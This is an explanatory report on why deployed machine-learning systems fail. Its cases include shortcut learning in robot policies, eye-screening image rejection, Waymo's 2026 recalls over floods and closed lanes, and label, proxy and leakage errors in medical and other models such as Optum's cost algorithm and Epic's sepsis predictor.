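The experiments also showed that some models relied on shortcuts. Several did well when the researchers added distracting objects but much worse when the target object was moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised its position. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks without instructions as with them. When the researchers changed the instructions, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. A model that ignores instructions can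 still pass the standard test if each scene always comes with the same task, because the picture alone is then enough to choose the movement.

Real sites seldom change in only one respect, and changes that occur together reduce a model's success more than their separate effects suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time under the original conditions, 59.7% with a new camera position and 85.8% with new lighting. If the two changes acted independently, it should succeed about 53% of the time with both (0.597 × 0.858 / 0.971). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts per pair, and consistently found lower success rates than independence would predict.

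Newer models do better overall, but the improvement is uneven. On the same benchmark, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all changes and 96.2% with a different starting pose, where no model in the 2025 comparison reached 51%. Its success rate is only 60.9% when the camera moves, compared with about 76% for the best competitor. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), whose model describes movements relative to the camera's view instead of in fixed room coordinates, reports 98.3% under changed lighting and 69.7% under changed camera positions. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds 88.1% of the time with image noise, but its success rate drops by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moves. The developers trained these models in different ways, so small differences between papers mean little, but the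 large ones show that a model that is robust to one kind of change can still fail badly under another.

All these figures come from simulation, and they may overstate how well models with a wrist camera perform, since the benchmark moves only the camera that watches the scene. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blanks out the wrist view in both training and testing. It also tests a physical robot, using training data from several synchronised cameras and then placing the test camera where none of them had been. Physical trials are slow because someone has to move the camera and put the objects back after every attempt, whereas LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 simulated tasks. But a simulator leaves out things its programmers did not think of, such as grease on the lens. Simulated scores are good evidence about which changes a model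 has trouble with, but they do not measure how often robots fail in a factory.

### Maintenance and varied training data

When an instrument has changed, the most direct remedy is to restore it by, for example, cleaning the lens, refocusing the camera or tightening its mount. This doesn't require changing the model, but someone on site has to know that it matters and have time to do it. A few of the teams that Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed taught operators and field partners about the data, and said that people who were comfortable with the system gave them better data. Some also checked incoming examples for odd changes and retrained the model when its performance fell. Statistical drift monitoring partly automates those checks. Maintaining instruments doesn't address changes in the surroundings, such as a new road or a new banking rule.

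Developers can instead prepare the model for imperfect inputs. In rare cases, interviewees deliberately added noisy or artificially altered images to their training data. One said that this lowers the quality of the dataset but improves the model.

The two-parameter model shows why. If the training set includes blurred photographs of diseased eyes with the correct label, *a* and *b* are no longer always equal. The model must then satisfy both *u* + *v* = 1 and 0.9*u* + 0.2*v* = 1, and the only solution is roughly *u* = 1.14 and *v* = −0.14. The random starting values therefore no longer affect how the trained model handles this blur. To handle a change in colour, it would also need training examples with that change.

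Results from LIBERO-Plus fit this account. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under varied conditions and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. The model's success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. The paper describes this as robustness to unseen variation, which is generous, since the same software generated both the training and test variations. The model may not have seen the particular camera positions before, but it had trained on the same kinds of change.

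Varied training data can't restore information that the camera never captured. If a photograph is so blurred that the damaged vessels are invisible, no amount of training will let the model find them, and it may be safest for the model to give no result.

### What a refusal costs

A system can estimate an image's quality first and refuse to grade it unless the quality is above a threshold. Staff can then see a failure that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Refusing also raises the published accuracy, because the hardest images are left out of the calculation. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) points out that many eye-screening studies test on high-quality images and overlook poor or missing ones.

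Brant and colleagues explain that the developers of the system in Tamil Nadu set its quality threshold high to protect grading accuracy, and that a clinic could in principle choose another setting. In their sample of 4,537 images, the model rejected 947 as ungradable for retinopathy and graded 674 as showing moderate or worse retinopathy. More images qualified for referral because the model could not grade them than because it found retinopathy at that level. Macular oedema is a separate ground for referral and overlaps with both groups. The ophthalmologists found only 596 images ungradable, so they could grade at least 351 (37%) of the 947 that the model rejected.

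The model rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suspect the cause is cataracts, similar clouding of the eye, and pupils that do not open fully, but they could not check this. Using the same quality threshold for every image therefore sends older patients on more of the unnecessary journeys.

Many patients don't make the journey. Suppose that 1,000 people have rejected photographs, that 100 of them are ill, and that 35.9% of those referred reach a specialist, as in the AI group of the Tanzanian trial reported by LSHTM. The clinic could refer all of them. It could lower the threshold and let the model guess, with a sensitivity and specificity of, say, 70% on these poor images. Or it could do what Beede's team did and have a specialist look at each photograph first. If the specialist can read 37% of the images and makes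 no mistakes, the results are:

| | Told to travel | Make the journey | Ill people who reach a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 359 | 36 |
| Let the model guess | 340 | 122 | 25 |
| Specialist checks the photograph first | 667 | 239 | 36 |

Guessing saves the most journeys, but 11 fewer ill people reach a specialist. Checking the photographs first saves a third of the journeys without reducing the number of ill people who reach a specialist. The assumption about attendance is probably optimistic, because patients told only that the picture was unclear have less reason to travel than those told they may have a disease. Checking also takes up specialists' time, and Thailand had one retinal specialist for every 22,500 people with diabetes.

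## Why do unusual road situations keep defeating self-driving cars?

A self-driving car on a freeway has to respond to every scene its sensors pick up, whereas an eye-screening system can refuse to grade a blurred photograph and let staff take another. Even stopping is dangerous in a live lane. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has run into this problem repeatedly with its driverless robotaxis.

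When a vehicle maker in the United States finds a safety defect, it must report the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. This is called a recall even if the remedy is a software update that requires no workshop visit. Four of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concern situations that most human drivers handle without much trouble: a flooded road, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and a police officer directing traffic.

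### Floods, cones and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. The fault was therefore in how the software responded to the water, not in detecting it, and Waymo gave no deeper cause.

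The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was possible. It had not finished the permanent remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA wrote back that Waymo would have to describe one in an amended report. If the interim remedy keeps cars away from deep water on fast roads, a lack of further incidents won't show whether the software has improved enough to stop for it.

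Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring incidents, which led Waymo to decide in June on a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Two news reports describe the November recall, which covered 4,488: Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Together they give this sequence:

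| 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars detect and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, began a software update on 16 June and began to resume on 25 June |
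| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Withdrew from freeways nationwide |

Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents. Sometimes the software had not recognised the construction zone, and sometimes it had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update addressed both, and it also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. In addition, Waymo expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that had entered one. (Remote assistance means human staff who answer questions from an automated vehicle that is unsure how to proceed.)

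The first of the autumn incidents came 98 days after Waymo began to resume freeway driving, so the June remedy had not solved the problem, though it may have reduced it. Incident counts alone can't show whether it did, because Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring. Wilkins quotes the defect in the November recall as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which sounds much like one of the two defects from June. Rivers reports that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, and that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

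The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic at an intersection, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, so it is too early to tell whether the update worked.

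An earlier fix for a similar defect gives some reason for doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

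### Why these situations are hard

Unusual situations such as floods defeat self-driving cars partly because they are rare and may be missing from the training data. A fleet may record millions of miles of ordinary freeway for every flooded mile. Engineers can simulate floods, but only the kinds they think of.

Construction zones are not especially rare, but they cause trouble because temporary signs contradict the map. Waymo's cars use maps prepared in advance. On nearly every mile, the lanes on the map match what the cameras detect, so a system can do very well in tests while relying too heavily on the map. In a construction zone, the car has to follow a row of plastic cones instead. But some cones have just been left on the shoulder or are being carried on a truck, and a car that braked for every cone would also be a hazard.

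The software must also weigh one danger against another. Waymo has not published how its software does this, but invented numbers show how a car could detect the cones and still drive between them. Suppose the software gives each possible manoeuvre a penalty and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest one. Staying behind a truck that is braking hard has a penalty of 6, and crossing a line of cones has a penalty of 4, so the car crosses. If engineers raise the penalty for crossing cones to 10, the car will stay behind the truck. Later, an officer waves traffic through the cones to get it around a crash. If ignoring an officer has a penalty of 8, the car will not move. Engineers can raise that penalty too, but each change affects more than the situation that prompted it.

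The meaning of a scene can also depend on somebody's intentions. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 so that a crew could clear debris, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes video of a Waymo car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. The gap existed only because the police wanted the road beyond it empty, whereas a gap in stopped traffic is usually a chance to move ahead.

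In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls also being confused by a first traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police. Hogan concludes that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that the social part was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. This explains the traffic break and the hand signals well. It explains the flood less well, because deep water is dangerous whatever anyone intends, and the car had already detected it.

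Following hand signals also requires memory. If a bus blocks the car's view of an officer who has told it to wait, the car should keep waiting, but if the officer has finished and left, waiting blocks the intersection. The cameras show no officer in either case, so the software has to work out whether the officer is still there from what happened a few seconds earlier and what other drivers are doing. The school-bus defect was similar in that the car stopped correctly but then set off too soon.

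### How rare events add up

A large fleet of self-driving cars will fail regularly even if each car handles nearly every unusual situation correctly. Engineers call the many situations that are individually rare the long tail. Suppose there are 1,000 types of unusual situation and a car meets each type once in 5 million miles on average, so that it meets one of them every 5,000 miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week covers 4 million miles and has 800 such encounters. If the software handles 99% of them correctly, the fleet fails eight times a week.

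A person who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet two or three unusual situations a year. If there were 1,000 equally common types, that person would meet any particular type only once in 400 years. People therefore have to cope with most of these situations without having practised them. Test driving doesn't solve the problem for the software, because in a million miles the cars would meet only about 180 of the 1,000 types.

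How quickly engineers can reduce the eight weekly failures depends on how the failures are distributed across the 1,000 types of unusual situation. If the software handled 990 types perfectly and always failed at the other ten, the fleet would meet each of those ten about once every nine days. Engineers would soon know all ten, and each successful repair would remove a tenth of the failures. If the software instead failed 1% of the time at every type, any given type would cause a failure only once in about two and a half years, and repairing it would remove a thousandth of the failures.

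Waymo's record on closed lanes doesn't quite fit either pattern. The problem recurred often enough for engineers to study it, yet it continued after several attempted fixes. Closed lanes may include many situations that look different to the software. In April, the cars missed signs at the ramps, while in May they drove through gaps between cones, and a fix for one might do little for the other. The updates may also not have been good enough, and the published incidents fit both explanations.

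The calculation also assumes that failures happen independently, but Waymo's did not. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones, whereas human drivers vary, and one who enters a closed lane by mistake may be the only one to do so that day. If the eight weekly failures in the example came in groups of five, the fleet would average 1.6 groups a week, and about one week in five would pass without a failure (e^−1.6 = 0.20). If the failures were independent, a week without one would occur about once in 3,000 weeks.

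### Keeping cars out of trouble

An operator that can't yet fix the software can keep the cars away from the situations they handle badly. The conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as places, weather and speeds, are its operational design domain. The expected number of failures is

miles driven × unusual situations per mile × chance of mishandling each one.

Better software reduces the last factor, while a narrower domain reduces the middle one and takes effect immediately, before anyone knows the root cause. Waymo applied its restrictions on the same day as the San Antonio flood, but in the spring it began installing new software only four weeks after the Bay Area incidents.

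Waymo's domain in California grew for most of the year before the freeway ban. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways throughout the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited recurring incursions into active construction zones. In one, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, probably the same three cars as in the 9 November incident.

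The order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), the company had been driving on them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year. The state's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

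Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map and don't move, but Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police detour it onto one. Floods are harder to exclude. Waymo also paused service during floods in November 2026, but weather is only an indirect measure of how deep the water is on a particular road. A cautious weather rule cancels trips on roads that stay dry, and no weather rule would cover flooding from a burst water main.

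Public officials can also close areas to automated vehicles at short notice. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that these vehicles may not enter during a public safety incident and must leave if they are already inside. Such zones would help at a fire or a large crash, where officials have time to define them. They are less suited to a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over in minutes.

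Fog and glare are also difficult because they impair the cameras that should detect them. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency widened the case to about 3.2 million vehicles and moved it to an engineering analysis, the stage before it may seek a recall. A central question is whether the software detects that its cameras can no longer see well and warns the driver in time. The Waymo car in San Antonio, by contrast, had detected the hazard but made a bad decision about it.

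Restricting the conditions in which self-driving cars operate makes the excluded trips less safe if people still take them with human drivers who crash more often. Waymo argues that human drivers do crash more often than its cars.

### Fewer serious crashes

In September 2026, Waymo said that its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in the report on the recalls. Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. It compares this with a human crash rate for similar roads in the same areas, which it estimates from police reports and traffic data and corrects for unreported minor crashes.

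The comparison is Waymo's own, but insurance claims provide some supporting evidence. In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Other people file those claims, so Waymo has less influence over what gets counted. But Waymo staff co-wrote the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent. It also predates most of the expansion onto freeways.

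A 95% reduction in serious crashes is compatible with repeated failures at closed lanes. Many serious crashes by human drivers involve alcohol, speeding or inattention, and software doesn't drink or look at a phone. Take these invented figures for 100 million miles of driving:

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes in ordinary driving | 20 | 0.5 |
| Closed lanes entered by mistake | 10 | 100 |
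| Serious crashes in closed lanes, at 1 per 200 entries | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| All serious crashes | 20.05 | 1.0 |

The robotaxis here are ten times as likely as human drivers to enter a closed lane, yet they have 95% fewer serious crashes. Half of their serious crashes happen in closed lanes, so preventing those would halve their serious-crash rate, while preventing the same kind of crash among human drivers would barely change the human rate.

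The crash statistics therefore support Waymo's argument that its cars prevent injuries, but they can't show that the cars are safe in every condition. They leave out any entry into a closed lane that ends without a collision. An average over past miles is also weak evidence about a kind of road that made up few of those miles, and freeways were available in only some of Waymo's cities. Weather may also distort the comparison with human drivers. If robotaxis stay off the road during a flood while people keep driving, the human crash rate includes dangerous hours that the robotaxi rate doesn't, unless analysts adjust for this.

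The DMV based its ban on the danger in construction zones, a narrower concern than the overall crash rate. Its spokesperson, quoted by Rivers, said that construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present in the zones Waymo's cars kept entering. The 11 autumn incidents without a collision are weak evidence that those workers are safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, 11 in a row would pass without one about one time in 20 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

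## What goes wrong when the builders do not know the field?

Developers of self-driving cars know that a car should stay out of a closed lane, but developers in medicine, insurance or conservation often lack such basic knowledge of the field they are building for. They still have to decide what the model should predict, which past answers to treat as correct, which examples represent the task and which inputs the model may use. Sambasivan and colleagues found that developers often made these decisions without experts in the field, whom they mostly asked to collect data or to help after something had gone wrong. Testing can fail to reveal a bad decision, because developers usually build the tests on the same assumptions as the model.

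### Predicting cost instead of illness

Some American hospitals and insurers offer extra nursing care and appointments to chronically ill patients. An algorithm that Optum sold, according to Becker's Hospital Review, helped choose the patients. Its designers used past spending on health care as a measure of medical need. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer explains that cost is attractive because it sums up many health needs in one number, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

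*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores an algorithm used to select patients for extra help with signs of illness in 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. They had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and the algorithm in effect scored lower spending as better health. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, but would have made up 46.5% without the disparity.

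Suppose each point on an illness scale leads to $1,000 of care a year for people who can easily see a doctor, and $700 for people who can't. A programme that admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000 will admit people with good access at 7 points and people with poor access at 10. The predictions can be perfectly accurate for both groups, so comparing them with actual spending would not reveal the problem.

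The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a different target for the algorithm to predict, which combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that changing the target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Either figure is a large improvement, but it does not show that patients became healthier.

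Ignorance may not fully explain the original choice. Hospitals and insurers also run these programmes to save money, so some may have wanted to find expensive patients. But they could weigh that aim against medical need only if someone knew that spending depends on access to care as well as on illness.

### Past decisions as ground truth

Developers often take their labels from decisions people made in their ordinary work. A practitioner in India who worked on credit assessment told Sambasivan and colleagues that insurers' past decisions to accept or deny claims were wrong 10 to 15% of the time. Nobody could correct them afterwards, and two assessors might well disagree about the same claim. The figure is one person's estimate, and an exact error rate is hard to define when assessors disagree.

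Wrong labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose an insurer decided 120 of 1,000 claims wrongly. In 80 of these cases, staff rejected a valid claim because it came on an unusual form, and the other 40 were scattered slips. A developer tests two models against the insurer's records:

| | Decides every claim correctly | Correct except that it rejects unusual forms |
|---|---|---|
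| Claims decided correctly | 1,000 | 920 |
| Decisions that match the records | 880 | 960 |
| Measured accuracy | 88% | 96% |

The developer will pick the worse model. Collecting more decisions from the same insurer wouldn't help, because they would contain the same pattern. But an experienced assessor who reread the claims where the two models differ would probably notice that all 80 came on the same form.

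The usual safeguard is to have several experts label each case independently and measure how often they agree, as Gulshan and colleagues did for retinal photographs. Many of the developers Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed lacked the money or time to do this.

### Records that left out most of the poaching

Another of the Indian developers worked on a model that predicted where poachers would strike, so that patrols could go there. After deployment, the patrollers disputed the predicted locations. When the developers worked more closely with the patrollers, they learned that the model's data was missing most poaching attacks.

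One plausible reason for such gaps is that patrols record only the attacks they find. Suppose two valleys each have 50 attacks a year. If patrols spend 80% of their time in the northern valley and find attacks in proportion, they will record 40 there and 10 in the south. A model trained on these records will rate the north as four times as dangerous, and it will pass a test on held-out records because they are skewed in the same way. If managers then send every patrol north, the next year's records will contain no southern attacks.

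Sambasivan and colleagues describe a similar danger in the real project. Patrollers were already short of resources, and bad predictions could have concentrated patrols in some areas while poaching moved to others. Developers of wildlife models also learned late that they needed to know whether a person in the area was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher, whether the land was farmland or forest, and where the water was. Patrollers could have told them much of this at the start. Sambasivan and colleagues do not report whether a corrected model reduced poaching.

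### Inputs that give the answer away

A model can also look good because one of its inputs contains the answer. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) discusses a study that used blood-pressure drugs as a feature to predict high blood pressure. Patients usually take these drugs because a doctor has already diagnosed them, so the feature makes the task trivial for diagnosed patients but doesn't help with a new patient who is still undiagnosed.

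This is a form of data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan define as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Because the relationship is absent from the cases the test is meant to represent, the test score is usually too high.

Any careful programmer can check for some kinds of leakage, such as copies of the same image in the training and test sets, but other kinds require some understanding of the subject. One study of tissue samples used different images of the same patients for training and testing, so its score did not measure performance on new patients. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem, so Kapoor and Narayanan offer no general rules and ask researchers to justify their features with domain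 expertise.

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. The number of reviews behind the list also rose, from 22 to 41, so the increase doesn't mean that leakage became more common. The totals don't give an error rate either, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors. They consider their count a lower bound because most reviewers didn't check the papers' code. The share of papers with errors ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

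All these papers make scientific claims, and most of the models never reached a user. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a company can often detect leakage in a product by deploying it on a small scale first. Detecting it this way requires someone to compare the live results with reliable answers.

### Models for COVID-19 scans

Chest-imaging research in the first months of the pandemic combined several of these mistakes. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts et al., 2021) reviewed models that used X-rays or CT scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course. The search found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020. An initial screening left 415, and a check on the quality of their methods and documentation left 62. Roberts and colleagues judged none of the models in those 62 studies fit for clinical use.

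Princeton University's list records leakage in 16 of the 62 papers, including missing test sets, duplicate images and biased samples. Duplicates were easy to overlook because some public collections included images from others. A team that downloaded two overlapping collections could train and test on the same image.

Some teams compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five who did not. A model could then do well by telling children from adults, without learning anything about the disease. A radiologist would recognise a small child's chest at a glance, but a developer who downloaded a folder labelled "normal" or "pneumonia" might not think to ask how old the patients were.

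The review covers research papers from a period of less than a year, so it provides little evidence about products that companies developed later with better data. It also can't show how many of the mistakes a radiologist on the team would have prevented.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

One model with a similar weakness did reach patients, in hundreds of hospitals. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records in many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives.

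Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

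The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts matter most for patients with sepsis whose doctors have not given them antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 of these patients.

The choice of labels explains part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh considers Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he does not call its analysis wrong.

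Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so treatment that had already begun could raise the score. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m., and the order raises the next score. At 2:55 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation would credit the model with predicting sepsis before it began, although the doctor already suspected it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55 minutes was the median gap between antibiotic orders and formal criteria at Michigan.

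Even a useless model can get a good score this way. If doctors order antibiotics early for 80% of patients who turn out to have sepsis and 20% of those who don't, a program that only checks for an antibiotic order has an AUC of 0.80, even though doctors would learn nothing new from its alerts.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the real model depended on doctors' actions. They looked for orders of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests, all of which suggest that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 77,582 hospital stays, the results depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

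| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Also before any sign that a doctor suspected it | 0.47 | 20% |

The last AUC is slightly worse than chance. An Epic spokesperson, quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patient outcomes.

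An alert that adds no medical information may still prompt busy staff to act on what they already suspect, so a poor AUC doesn't rule out a benefit. A randomised trial in Ohio, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022), gives some support for this. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when the model's alerts went to emergency doctors and pharmacists, compared with 3.0 hours without the alerts.

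### Newer versions

These results describe the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, trained it on Sepsis-3, a definition that specialists had agreed on, and let hospitals tune it to their own past patients. A 2025 validation by Currey and Tarabichi found an AUC of 0.90 across 35,076 emergency department visits, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

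The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, which broadly agree with the outside results. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, and that the results varied widely.

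The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Having less data early on might have explained the original model's collapse in this test, but the new version also has less data at that point. The new version may still depend on doctors' suspicions to some extent. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that a locally trained copy's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

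False alarms are still common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Tuttle and colleagues measured performance in two ways at the same Boston-area hospitals and got very different results. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per hospital stay, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

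Counting one score per hospital stay makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. But Tuttle and colleagues tested a version not tuned to the local patients. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy and found an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

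In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using the new version of its model and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Are experts the remedy?

Experts would probably have caught several of these mistakes, but experts often disagree. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits. The definition most common in research gave 5,832 cases, the one for public health surveillance gave 3,881, and the one for hospital quality reporting gave 2,366. The same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

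An agreed definition may also be wrong for the purpose. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Even a model that predicts Sepsis-3 onset perfectly could therefore alert doctors too late.

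Experts' time is also expensive. Ophthalmologists had to grade each of Gulshan and colleagues' 128,175 retinal photographs at least three times, or about 385,000 grades in total. At 30 seconds per grade, that is about 3,200 hours of work. A small company might understandably postpone this expense until something goes wrong, but by then it may be too late to repair the data. Some of the developers Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed relied on underwater exploration or surveys of farmers that they could afford only once, and they could not always bring an expert.

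The strongest argument against relying on experts comes from the history of machine learning. Researchers in language processing like to repeat a remark attributed to Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. Image recognition also improved by relying less on human design. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had to name the object in a photograph, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network that learned its own features. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used features that people had designed.

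This is good evidence against having experts design features by hand when there is plenty of data. It is much weaker evidence against having them choose the target or the labels. In ImageNet, people had already decided what each photograph showed, and almost anyone can recognise a dog. The retinal network also learned its own features, but from ophthalmologists' grades. Learned features would not have fixed Optum's algorithm, because it would still have predicted cost.

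Several papers reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all of these papers. Once they corrected it, the complex models were not substantially better.

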